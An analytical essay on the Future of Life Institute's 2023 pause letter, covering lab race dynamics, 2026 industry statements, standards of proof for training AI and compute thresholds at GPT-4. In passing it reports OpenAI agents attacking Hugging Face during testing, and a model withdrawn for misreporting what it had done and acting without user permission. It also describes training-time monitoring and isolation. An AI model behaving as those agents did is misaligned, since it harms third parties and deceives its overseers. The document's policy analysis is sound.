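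FLI asked for a verifiable pause, and in the two-lab game a lab needs to know whether its rival has stopped. But in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, it is usually safer if labs do not know how capable their rivals are. Auditors could in principle confirm that a lab had stopped training without revealing how good its models were, though the letter does not distinguish between these two kinds of information.

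### Evidence of a race in 2023

The labs competed openly. Struckman and Kupiec quote Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as saying "a race starts today" when the company launched a version of its Bing search engine built on ChatGPT's technology. At Google, a member of the management team declared a "code red", moved the company's focus to AI projects and set up a faster review process to release products sooner. Struckman and Kupiec took both accounts from press reports.

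Google's faster review is better evidence than Nadella's remark for the danger that Armstrong and colleagues describe, although a quick review can still be careful. Nadella's remark shows that Microsoft was competing, but he did not sound as if he wished he could stop. Microsoft was far behind Google in search and had a lot to gain. A company in that position may prefer racing while its rivals pause to a joint pause, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

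The signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed disagreed about why the labs were unlikely to pause. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought that the companies feared a winner-take-all competition and would probably not pause, partly because they did not trust each other. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to deliver AGI would let researchers or ethicists get in the way. Kuipers was describing a trust dilemma, but on Perilli's account executives would race even if they trusted their rivals completely. The letter's failure does not show which explanation is right, because labs would probably have ignored it in either case.

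About a month after signing the letter, Tegmark blamed the pace of AI development on "Moloch" in an interview on Lex Fridman's podcast. Moloch is a monster in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, and Tegmark used the name for competitive pressures that push people towards results none of them chose. He said the labs were in a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, because everyone would lose if it produced an uncontrollable system. In September 2023 he told the Guardian that competition had kept the companies from stopping.

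Tegmark knew many people in the industry, so his opinion has some value. But he was also president of the Future of Life Institute, whose proposal depended on the labs being willing to stop together. In its answers to critics, the only support the institute offered for this willingness was that leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had acknowledged risks and called for regulation, which they could do without wanting a pause.

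### China, laggards and talk of a race

Many critics objected that other countries would catch up if American labs stopped. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied that the pause concerned only the largest development efforts and that six months was too short for others to catch up. This is a good answer for a six-month pause, but FLI had asked for "at least" that long and admitted on the same page that the governance measures it wanted would take longer. The answer is weaker for a pause long enough to put those measures in place.

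AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) gave a better reply. It argued that slowing American labs would also slow Chinese ones, because there would be less to steal and less capable models to distil, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. This works only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on American progress, so the paper suggested that the United States could relax its limits if China accelerated.

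A joint pause with China would remove the problem, but each side would need to know that the other had stopped. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares this verification problem with the one behind the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Similarly, a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

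Politics also makes trust harder. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto, 2026) reports that President Trump responded to calls for a slowdown in September 2026 by insisting that "whoever wins AI wins". If leaders believe this, the gap between winning and losing is as large as it can be, which is the case in which Roussel and colleagues find the least room for a pause.

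A pause would also help whoever was behind, including some signatories' employers, as Spinellis had complained. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, a few months after signing. A signatory with a selfish motive can still be right, so the motive matters less than the effect on the race. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a smaller lead skimps more on safety, so the race could be more dangerous after the pause than before. FLI would presumably answer that the labs were to adopt shared safety protocols during the pause. That would help if the protocols were ready in time and the labs followed them.

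By 2026 critics were making the opposite complaint. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that regulation to slow AI down would protect established companies such as Anthropic, because newcomers could not afford to comply. Both complaints can be right, because a fixed cap on capability helps laggards catch up while expensive rules help leaders stay ahead.

Talking about a race may also make it worse. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what it would mean to lead in AI, and why Americans should expect to control a technology powerful enough to decide everything else. Leaders who never ask such questions may compete for a prize that does not exist. In the two-lab game, a lab that hears that its rivals are racing will lower its estimate of p, and if that estimate falls below two-thirds, it will race too. FLI's letter could have had this effect, but the labs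 probably learned nothing new about the race from it, since Nadella had already announced the race publicly. The letter also showed them that many respected people would support a pause.

### What the labs said in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards that the company must add as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

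Anthropic's rule change is close to what Armstrong and colleagues would predict, because how cautious a leader can be depends on its lead. It is also better evidence of competitive pressure than a speech, since Anthropic had set the rule for itself. But it does not prove that the company had no choice, because a company that simply wanted to keep building might have made the same change and given the same reason.

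In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that no actor was willing to stop alone. These people work inside the competition, so they are much better placed to describe it than FLI was in 2023.

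The AI company employees asked for less than FLI did. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this was a request to prepare, not to slow down immediately. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both made supportive statements. Supporting preparations requires very little of a company, so the statements are weak evidence that either would accept a pause.

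In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a commercial "race to the bottom" was making the risks of AI more acute and that companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside every frontier lab, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic, Amodei's company, committed to having the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race makes things worse but notes that Anthropic was winning it at the time.

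Amodei also identified an obstacle that FLI's letter had not mentioned, antitrust law. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) explains that he asked for an exemption so that rival labs could discuss joint limits. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that US courts could treat a deal on such limits as an agreement between competitors to restrict output. The voluntary joint pause that FLI requested in 2023 might have faced the same difficulty, since lawyers could advise a lab against joining even if it wanted to pause and trusted its rivals. A government moratorium would largely avoid this problem.

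The 2026 statements strongly support FLI's claim that competition makes it hard for labs to slow down, but not its claim that the labs already wanted a pause in 2023. Amodei wrote that the idea "made little sense back then", because researchers could not learn much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and wanted laws to limit its speed instead.

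A lab can stop on its own, at least partly. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But a lab cannot stop its rivals by itself, and a short pause after an embarrassing accident does it much less harm than a long one that lets competitors take its customers. The attack is evidence about whether labs can control their systems, but provides little evidence about whether they can control the race.

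How the labs respond to one another may be the most useful evidence of which game they are playing. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that after Anthropic committed to outside evaluators, Altman promised that OpenAI would adopt them too. Labs would behave this way in a trust dilemma, where one company's commitment makes it easier for the next to follow. But letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice for a lab than halting its training. Musk also backed Amodei but said that research itself was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He suggested that companies could choose not to release new capabilities to the public, which would leave them free to keep building more powerful systems in private.

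## The standard of proof before building

In its 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted developers to build powerful AI "only once we are confident" that its effects will be positive and its risks "manageable." This confidence had to be well justified, and greater for systems with larger potential effects. The letter was stricter than the 2026 suggestion by Musk, one of its signatories, to hold back only the release of new systems.

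The rule reverses the usual burden of proof. A company can normally write whatever software it likes unless somebody shows that it is dangerous. Under FLI's rule, it may not start until there are good grounds for thinking the system is safe. This matters most when evidence is scarce. In 2023 nobody knew whether GPT-4 had goals of its own, so neither a regulator who had to prove danger nor a developer who had to prove safety would have had much evidence.

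A system must also meet two conditions, that its effects are positive and that its risks are manageable. A system that finds cures for diseases but that nobody can switch off meets only the first, while one that people can easily switch off but mostly use for fraud meets only the second. International guidance on radiation similarly requires that a new use of radiation do more good than harm and that its users keep doses as low as they reasonably can. For AI, positive effects are probably harder to show than manageable risks. No technology would pass if every effect had to be good. If the good only has to outweigh the bad, the developers of a general-purpose system must still predict what millions of people will do with it.

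Finally, the rule applies to development as well as release, because a model can do harm before it has any customers, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. A rule about release alone would also leave dangerous models in existence. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company said the model was not always honest about what it had done and pressed on with tasks without asking the user's permission. The check before release worked, but OpenAI had already trained the model and hoped to train later ones from the same base.

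### Four standards in one letter

FLI used four different phrases for how safe a system should be. Besides "confident" and "manageable", it wrote that the safety protocols it wanted should make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In a footnote to that phrase, FLI claimed "ample legal precedent" and cited the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. FLI said these principles require that AI systems "function appropriately and do not pose unreasonable safety risk". The term "legal precedent" overstates the principles' status, since they are not legally binding.

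The table lists the four roughly from the strictest to the most lenient.

| Wording | What it limits | Evidence that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" | Both the risk and the doubt about it | Independent experts search for plausible routes to serious harm and find that developers have closed them all |
| "confident" | The doubt | A well-supported argument that most informed people accept, though some doubts remain |
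| "manageable" | The risk | Tests and drills in which people notice a failure, stop it and repair the damage |
| no "unreasonable safety risk" | The risk, weighed against benefits and the cost of precautions | An assessment showing that developers have dealt with known hazards and that the remaining risk is worth bearing |

The ranking is only rough because "beyond a reasonable doubt" is about how sure people must be, while "unreasonable safety risk" is about how much danger they may accept. Most countries regard the risk of driving as reasonable, for instance, although nobody doubts that cars will kill people.

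The phrases are therefore compatible. The most sensible reading of the footnote is that developers must show, beyond a reasonable doubt, that a system poses no unreasonable risk, which is far easier than showing that it is harmless. FLI's later *Policymaking in the Pause* supports this reading. It repeats "beyond a reasonable doubt" but also calls for auditors to certify systems whose developers have reduced the risks and disclosed any remaining ones "deemed tolerable".

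### How sure is sure enough

FLI gave no formula for how confidence should grow with the stakes. The simplest is to fix the expected loss that people will tolerate, meaning the number of deaths multiplied by their probability. If L is the tolerable loss and N is the number of people a failure would kill, the highest acceptable probability of failure is

p = L ÷ N

The table shows the result for a tolerable loss of one death and of a hundred.

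| Deaths if the system fails | Highest acceptable p, L = 1 | Highest acceptable p, L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 8 billion | 1 in 8 billion | 1 in 80 million |

"Beyond a reasonable doubt" is much too weak for the largest harms on this scale. Lawyers rarely put a number on the phrase, but suppose it means 99% sure. A 1% chance of killing everyone is an expected loss of 80 million people. If the tolerable expected loss is one death, being 99% sure is enough only for a system that could kill at most a hundred people. FLI's strictest-sounding phrase therefore conflicts with its own sliding scale, unless even a small doubt counts as reasonable when the stakes are high enough.

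Testing alone cannot provide the confidence that the scale requires. If a system passes n independent tests in a row, one can be 95% sure that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 tests, and below 1 in 8 billion about 24 billion. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and the system would have to behave the same way in both. Bostrom doubted that it would.

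The formula leaves out benefits, which would justify a higher p. It also makes the death of everyone only 8,000 times as bad as the death of a million people, so anyone who counts the generations who would never be born will want a lower p.

### When nobody knows the probability

Nobody can estimate p accurately for AI. Carlsmith's low and high guesses for the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 were about 1% and 40%. *Policymaking in the Pause* cites a 2022 survey of over 700 AI experts, nearly half of whom put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome at 10% or more. These figures include permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so they do not translate directly into deaths. But even 1% is 80 million times the limit of 1 in 8 billion, so people who disagree about the exact probability of the worst case can still agree that it is too high.

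A weakness of this argument is that the estimates cover all AI over many years, whereas FLI's rule applies to one system at a time. The model after GPT-4 could have carried only a tiny share of the total risk, and the estimates do not include a figure for it.

A developer might reply with a detailed argument that its system is extremely safe. *Probing the Improbable*, a 2010 paper by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, points out that the argument itself might be wrong. Suppose a safety argument puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 8 billion, but there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a mistake, in which case the chance of catastrophe is 1%. The overall chance is then about 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. To get back to about 1 in 8 billion, the chance of a mistake would have to be less than 1 in 80 million, and no argument about a new technology is that reliable.

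With a tolerable loss this small, the rule amounts to a ban on any system that might kill everyone. A developer could still satisfy it by limiting the damage instead of proving that failure is nearly impossible. If containment guaranteed that a failure could kill no more than a thousand people, a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure would be acceptable. This is a good reason to ask for "manageable" risks, as FLI did, though the developer would then have to show that the containment works.

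A developer who cannot estimate a system's risks fails the rule, since nobody can have well-justified confidence in such a system. Amodei objects to thinking of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what the models are doing and whether they are willing to hold them back. He is right that the chance of disaster is not fixed, but a developer who has reduced an unknown risk still does not know whether it is low enough.

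### Precaution and Sunstein's objection

Governments already use precautionary principles for environmental harm. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak one, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. It lets governments act without proof but does not require them to prohibit anything. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners issued in 1998, is stronger because it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. FLI's rule is of this stronger kind, and it specifies not building as the precaution. It is milder than a ban on every activity with an appreciable risk, because it allows manageable risks and requires less proof for smaller projects.

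The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong precautionary principles forbid both action and inaction, because both carry risks. A country that closes its nuclear power stations to prevent accidents may burn more coal, which also kills people through its smoke. He thought such principles seem to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

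The objection applies to the pause as well. In 2023 nobody could be sure that a pause would have positive effects and manageable risks, so FLI might have had to withdraw its proposal if it had applied its own rule to it. A pause might have delayed a useful medicine or helped a less careful developer to catch up.

FLI can defend treating the two differently because a lab that waits can still build later, while nobody can reverse a permanent loss of control. This is a good argument for a short pause but a weaker one for an indefinite pause, since deaths for lack of a treatment are also irreversible. Sunstein himself accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that the precaution does not cost too much or create equally grave dangers. A six-month halt to a few training runs might well meet those conditions, but a permanent ban would be much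 harder to justify this way.

### The cost of waiting

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, and Yann LeCun of Meta opposed the pause in an online discussion on 7 April 2023. Ng argued that AI was already creating value in fields such as education and health care, and that a six-month pause would harm people by slowing this down. LeCun compared calls for a pause to the Catholic Church's resistance to the printing press. He was willing to regulate products that reach the public but saw no reason to regulate research and development. He also thought it was too early to work out how to make human-level AI safe when no one had a design for it, likening this to designing seat belts for a car that does not exist.

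Suppose, very generously, that the next models would save a million lives a year. A six-month pause would then lead to 500,000 deaths. To justify that loss, the pause would have to reduce the chance of everyone dying by 500,000 ÷ 8 billion, or about 1 in 16,000. Someone who puts the total risk at 5% need only believe the pause would remove about one part in 800 of it. Someone who agrees with LeCun that dangerous systems are far off and that nobody can yet make them safer may think the pause would remove none of it, in which case any loss is too great. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether a pause would have reduced the risk at all, and much less about how valuable AI is.

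A pause would probably have done less harm than Ng suggested. FLI would have left GPT-4 and all weaker systems in use, so teachers and doctors could have kept finding new uses for them. In its answers to critics, FLI also argued that stepping back can speed up progress later. It cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted some experiments on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) agreed on rules for doing them safely. Biotechnology then made huge progress. This is good evidence that a short pause need not ruin a field, but it does not show that the pause caused the progress. Russell made a similar argument in *Policymaking in the Pause*, noting that the Chernobyl disaster "decimated the global nuclear industry". If an AI disaster had the same effect, carelessness could set progress back more than a pause would.

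LeCun's distinction between research and products has become less convincing since the Hugging Face attack, which took place during testing. His point about seat belts is stronger, because developers learn a lot about a system's safety by building it. A rule that requires proof first could prevent them from gathering the evidence needed for that proof. The usual way around this is to build in small steps and check at each one, but that works only if the behavior of a somewhat weaker system reliably predicts the behavior of the next.

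The argument about the downsides of a pause continues. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes the reasons Amodei gave in November 2026 for rejecting one: authoritarian states must not get there first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This puts the burden of proof back on those who want a pause, where it was before FLI's letter, since Anthropic will continue unless it is persuaded that AI cannot be built safely.

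### Later versions of the rule

FLI returned to the rule in October 2025 with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence. The ban would end only once the public strongly supported going ahead and there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do so safely and keep the system under control. The target is much narrower than in 2023, when FLI wanted to pause training of everything more powerful than GPT-4, but the test is stricter. It requires scientific consensus rather than the confidence of an unspecified "we", so a sizeable minority of worried experts could keep the prohibition in place. Public consent replaces the condition that effects must be positive. This answers FLI's complaint about unelected tech leaders more directly, because people can vote on a technology even if nobody can predict its effects.

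According to Common Dreams, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further still and permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. No amount of evidence would then be enough to allow building it.

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a paper addressed to the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, describes how a government might enforce the burden of proof. Miotti objects that responsible scaling policies like Anthropic's allow a company to continue until tests show that its models are dangerous. Under his proposal, a company would have to give regulators affirmative evidence of safety before training a model above a certain amount of compute. It might have to show that it understands how the model reaches its conclusions, that the model cannot deceive people on its own initiative, and that breaking its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. Above a higher compute limit,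 only a single international institution could build models.

Miotti models his standard on nuclear safety and reports that US regulators require less than a 0.1% chance that a reactor will raise cancer risks for people living nearby. The actual goal, set in 1986, is that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer from all other causes. Engineers can estimate this because they understand how radiation escapes and what it does to the body. Miotti admits that AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety, and Yudkowsky thought no such proof was within reach. Miotti's standard would therefore stop companies from building powerful systems at first. He answers LeCun's point about seat belts with the international institution, whose researchers could keep learning from such systems under strict security.

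Companies have moved towards a related idea, the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies the idea to development decisions, including training, and takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose "unacceptable risk". That standard is close to the OECD's wording and much weaker than "beyond a reasonable doubt", unless the argument must also be extremely strong.

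OpenAI's rules show how the requirement for proof has moved to earlier stages. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) committed the company to putting sufficient safeguards in place before deploying a model with "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm. It required safeguards during development as well only for "Critical" capability, which could open up new routes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, mainly covers models the company has already deployed to outside users.

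After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI applied a stricter rule to itself. It decided that its Astra models might have Critical capability in cyberattacks, and reported that a significant number of research tasks remained paused until they met a new security standard. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The ideal would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear power stations.

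OpenAI's September guidelines are the closest a leading lab had come to FLI's rule, but they differ from it in scope and in what counts as proof. They cover reinforcement learning, which follows pre-training, so a company could train an enormous model before having to show anything. They also do not cover deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. The measures include penalising models that cheat on tests, keeping records that an agent cannot alter, and an alarm that pauses a run and alerts a person on duty. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said that it cannot yet rely fully on alignment, so during training it depends heavily on monitoring models and isolating them from the internet. It therefore has to show that the risks are manageable rather than that the model is safe. Mowshowitz did not know whether the guidelines would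 be enough but thought that, if OpenAI fully carried them out, they would be "miles ahead" of current practice.

Two further proposals followed on 30 November. Amodei wanted companies to assess risks before training. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* reports that Amodei also wanted laws to stop companies from training or deploying more capable systems unless they met safety standards matched to those capabilities. This sliding scale is much like FLI's. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) explains that companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models passed a set level of capability.

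| Proposal | Proof before training? | Proof before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Yes | Yes, since the rule covers every later stage |
| *Policymaking in the Pause*, 2023 | A risk assessment before access to large amounts of compute | Yes, certification by outside auditors |
| Miotti | Yes, above a compute threshold | Yes |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards during development, for Critical capability only | Yes, from High capability upwards |
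| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | Yes, for superintelligence only | No separate rule |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Yes, before continuing reinforcement learning | Not covered |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Yes | Yes, with government-approved tests |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Before a model passes a capability threshold | No separate rule |

Someone also has to judge whether the standard of proof has been met. FLI wanted independent outside experts to audit and oversee the safety protocols, and Miotti would have government inspectors check the results. The companies still largely judge themselves. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks in November 2026, and The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. OpenAI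 proposed to set its capability thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between labs and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

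## Why the line was drawn at GPT-4

OpenAI used perplexity thresholds to try to define when a developer must show that a model is safe. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had instead named a model, asking labs to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". Everyone in the industry knew GPT-4, but OpenAI had kept its size and training compute secret, and FLI had not defined "powerful".

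### Three meanings of "more powerful"

"More powerful" could refer to a system's capability, its number of parameters (adjustable weights), or the compute used to train it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) used language that fits more than one of these. The letter's request is about power, but its title refers to "giant" experiments and its text to a race towards "ever-larger" models. In its answers to critics, FLI described the request as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4". On the same page, it replied to the complaint that nobody knew what "more powerful" meant. FLI wrote that most researchers consider the total computation in a training run a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but it did not propose a number.

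Size and compute differ because compute also depends on how much text the developer uses. A standard approximation for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. If a lab builds a model with half of GPT-4's parameters and trains it on four times as much text, it uses twice the compute. A limit on size would allow this model, while a limit on compute would forbid it.

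*OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over* (Meyer, 2023) reports that Altman told an audience at MIT in April 2023 that the era of "these giant models" was ending. He cared more about rapidly increasing capability than size, and was happy to use fewer parameters or combine several smaller models to achieve it. A limit on model size would hardly have affected that plan.

AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) describes leaked fundraising documents in which Anthropic proposed to spend a billion dollars on "Claude-next", a model 10 times more powerful than existing ones. The company estimated that training it would take on the order of 10^25 FLOP, about half of what researchers later estimated for GPT-4. FLI's line would have stopped Claude-next if the line was based on capability, but perhaps not if it was based on compute. The comparison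 is rough, since Anthropic may have been comparing Claude-next with models older than GPT-4.

FLI's fears were about capability, since size alone does not make a model dangerous. But a lab can only measure a model's capability properly after training it, which is too late for a rule about training. The lab does know the model's size and planned compute beforehand, and compute is the better guide to capability because it also reflects the amount of training text.

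### The reasons FLI gave for using compute

After publishing the letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) explained its interest in compute in *Policymaking in the Pause*. It wrote that the compute used to train a general-purpose system "largely correlates with its capabilities" and with the size of its risks. It added that governments can monitor compute more easily than talent, data or algorithms, because compute is fairly easy to measure and only a few companies supply advanced AI chips. FLI accepted that better chips and algorithms would reduce the resources needed for training, but expected that only the richest developers would be able to train the most powerful systems.

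FLI had also written that its request affected only "a very small pool of actors". *Policymaking in the Pause* supports this with an estimate by Ben Cottier of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. He calculated that OpenAI used about 7,000% more compute for GPT-4 than for GPT-3, or roughly 71 times as much, and about 700% more than Google had used for Minerva, the next closest model, or eight times as much. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer starting from Minerva would have needed a year and a half to reach GPT-4's level, because 4^1.5 = 8. A six-month pause at GPT-4 would therefore have affected only OpenAI and any rival that was growing much faster than the trend.

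Compute and capability are linked, as FLI's first reason assumes, but only loosely. Epoch AI tested the link by estimating the compute of several models from their benchmark scores, then comparing the estimates with the true figures. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was trained with only 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP but scored like a model trained with 4.6 × 10^24, so a regulator relying on compute would have underestimated its capability.

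The link between capability and risk is harder to test. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, nevertheless defend compute as a "pragmatic, albeit indirect" measure of risk. They argue that safety tests can find only the dangers that testers think of, whereas a compute limit applies before a model exists and doesn't require predicting how it might fail. They want governments to build the means of enforcing a pause, and one of them works for the campaign group PauseAI, but their argument doesn't depend on those aims. It is a good argument for limiting compute, but it doesn't help anyone decide where to set the limit.

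### Why the newest model

FLI gave reasons for limiting compute but never explained why the limit should be GPT-4, so the reasons for that choice have to be inferred. The most obvious is that a line at the newest released model affects no existing product. FLI wrote that its request left systems already on the market alone, but it presented this as reassurance, not as a reason for choosing GPT-4. A line at GPT-3.5 would have forced OpenAI to withdraw a product that people were already using, or at least explain why it could keep a forbidden model.

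Signatories could also support a line at GPT-4 without agreeing on where danger begins. Some worried about propaganda and some about extinction, so they would probably have chosen different thresholds, but they could still agree that developers should stop and think before going further. The line follows from FLI's claim that nobody can predict what the next model will be able to do. If that is true, nobody can calculate a safe limit either, and the most capable model that people have already used without disaster is a reasonable place to stop.

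There was little evidence from GPT-4's use, because OpenAI had released the model only about two weeks before the letter became public. According to Business Insider, OpenAI had finished training it more than six months before the release, so a lab could already have had a more powerful model that outsiders did not know about.

### Objections to the line

The line at GPT-4 marked how far the industry had got, and nothing suggests that the danger began just past it. The line may have been too low, in which case a pause would have delayed harmless systems, or too high. FLI warned about human-competitive AI and cited GPT-4 as evidence that it was arriving, so by FLI's own account the line left a potentially dangerous system in use. FLI could answer that the line had to be drawn somewhere and that companies would accept a halt more readily than a recall. Those are sensible political reasons,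 but they are unrelated to how dangerous GPT-4 was.

OpenAI kept GPT-4's compute secret, so other labs could not tell whether their next training runs would cross the line. Epoch AI later estimated GPT-4's compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP from the hardware and the length of training, and rated the estimate "low-precision". Epoch puts GPT-4 Turbo, a successor that OpenAI announced in November 2023, at 2.2 × 10^25. That would be just over the line, but the difference is much smaller than the likely error in the estimates. FLI could have avoided this problem by setting the line at a round number of FLOP, as later lawmakers did, or by asking OpenAI to give the figure to auditors in confidence.

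OpenAI responded most directly at the MIT event on 13 April 2023, where Altman complained that the letter lacked technical nuance (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He also confirmed that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, he added that OpenAI was doing other things "on top of GPT-4" that raised safety issues the letter had "totally left out". He agreed with parts of the letter and cited the months OpenAI had spent studying GPT-4 before release as an example of the care he supported.

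Altman was right about the gap, because a company can make a model more useful and more dangerous without training a larger one, by connecting it to the internet or letting it carry out tasks by itself. FLI's line would have allowed this if it referred to training compute. If it referred to capability, it is unclear whether a much improved GPT-4 would have counted as "more powerful than GPT-4". FLI made this harder to settle by also asking labs to make their existing systems more accurate and robust, since a more accurate system is in one sense more capable.

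Even if OpenAI was not training a larger model, the pause could still have bound other labs, which were trying to overtake GPT-4. Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023, and Epoch estimates that training it took 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice as much as GPT-4. Google probably did at least some of that training during the six months in question. Anthropic was raising money for Claude-next, though it may not have been ready to train it so soon. OpenAI could also have changed its plans at any time, so a promise from it would still have been worth something. But Google would probably have had to stop first, while OpenAI could have complied by keeping to its existing plans.

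### How a compute line ages

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. A limit that stays the same therefore allows more and more capable systems. Suppose that efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. The compute needed to match GPT-4 after t years is then

C(t) = C₀ ÷ g^t

where C₀ is the 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch estimates for GPT-4. With a threefold improvement each year, the reduction after three and a half years is 3^3.5 ≈ 47. By September 2026 a developer would need only about one forty-seventh of the original compute, or 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A run just below the old line would also produce a far better model than GPT-4, one that would have taken almost 10^27 FLOP with the methods of 2023.

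At the same rate, the reduction over six months is only a factor of about 1.7 (√3). A compute threshold would have become only slightly outdated during the pause FLI asked for, so this objection applies mainly to long pauses and permanent laws.

The threefold figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That works out at 2.8-fold a year, and their 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to anything from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Others have produced higher figures:

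- *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess by Amodei in 2025 of about fourfold a year.
- *From AGI to ASI* reports a later estimate of about sixfold for modern models.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also tries a more direct method, which gives anything from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of around tenfold. Its own verdict is that this method is "quite unreliable".
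- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looks at the least compute that any model has needed to reach each level of capability. It arrives at about 60-fold by averaging over those levels with subjective weights.

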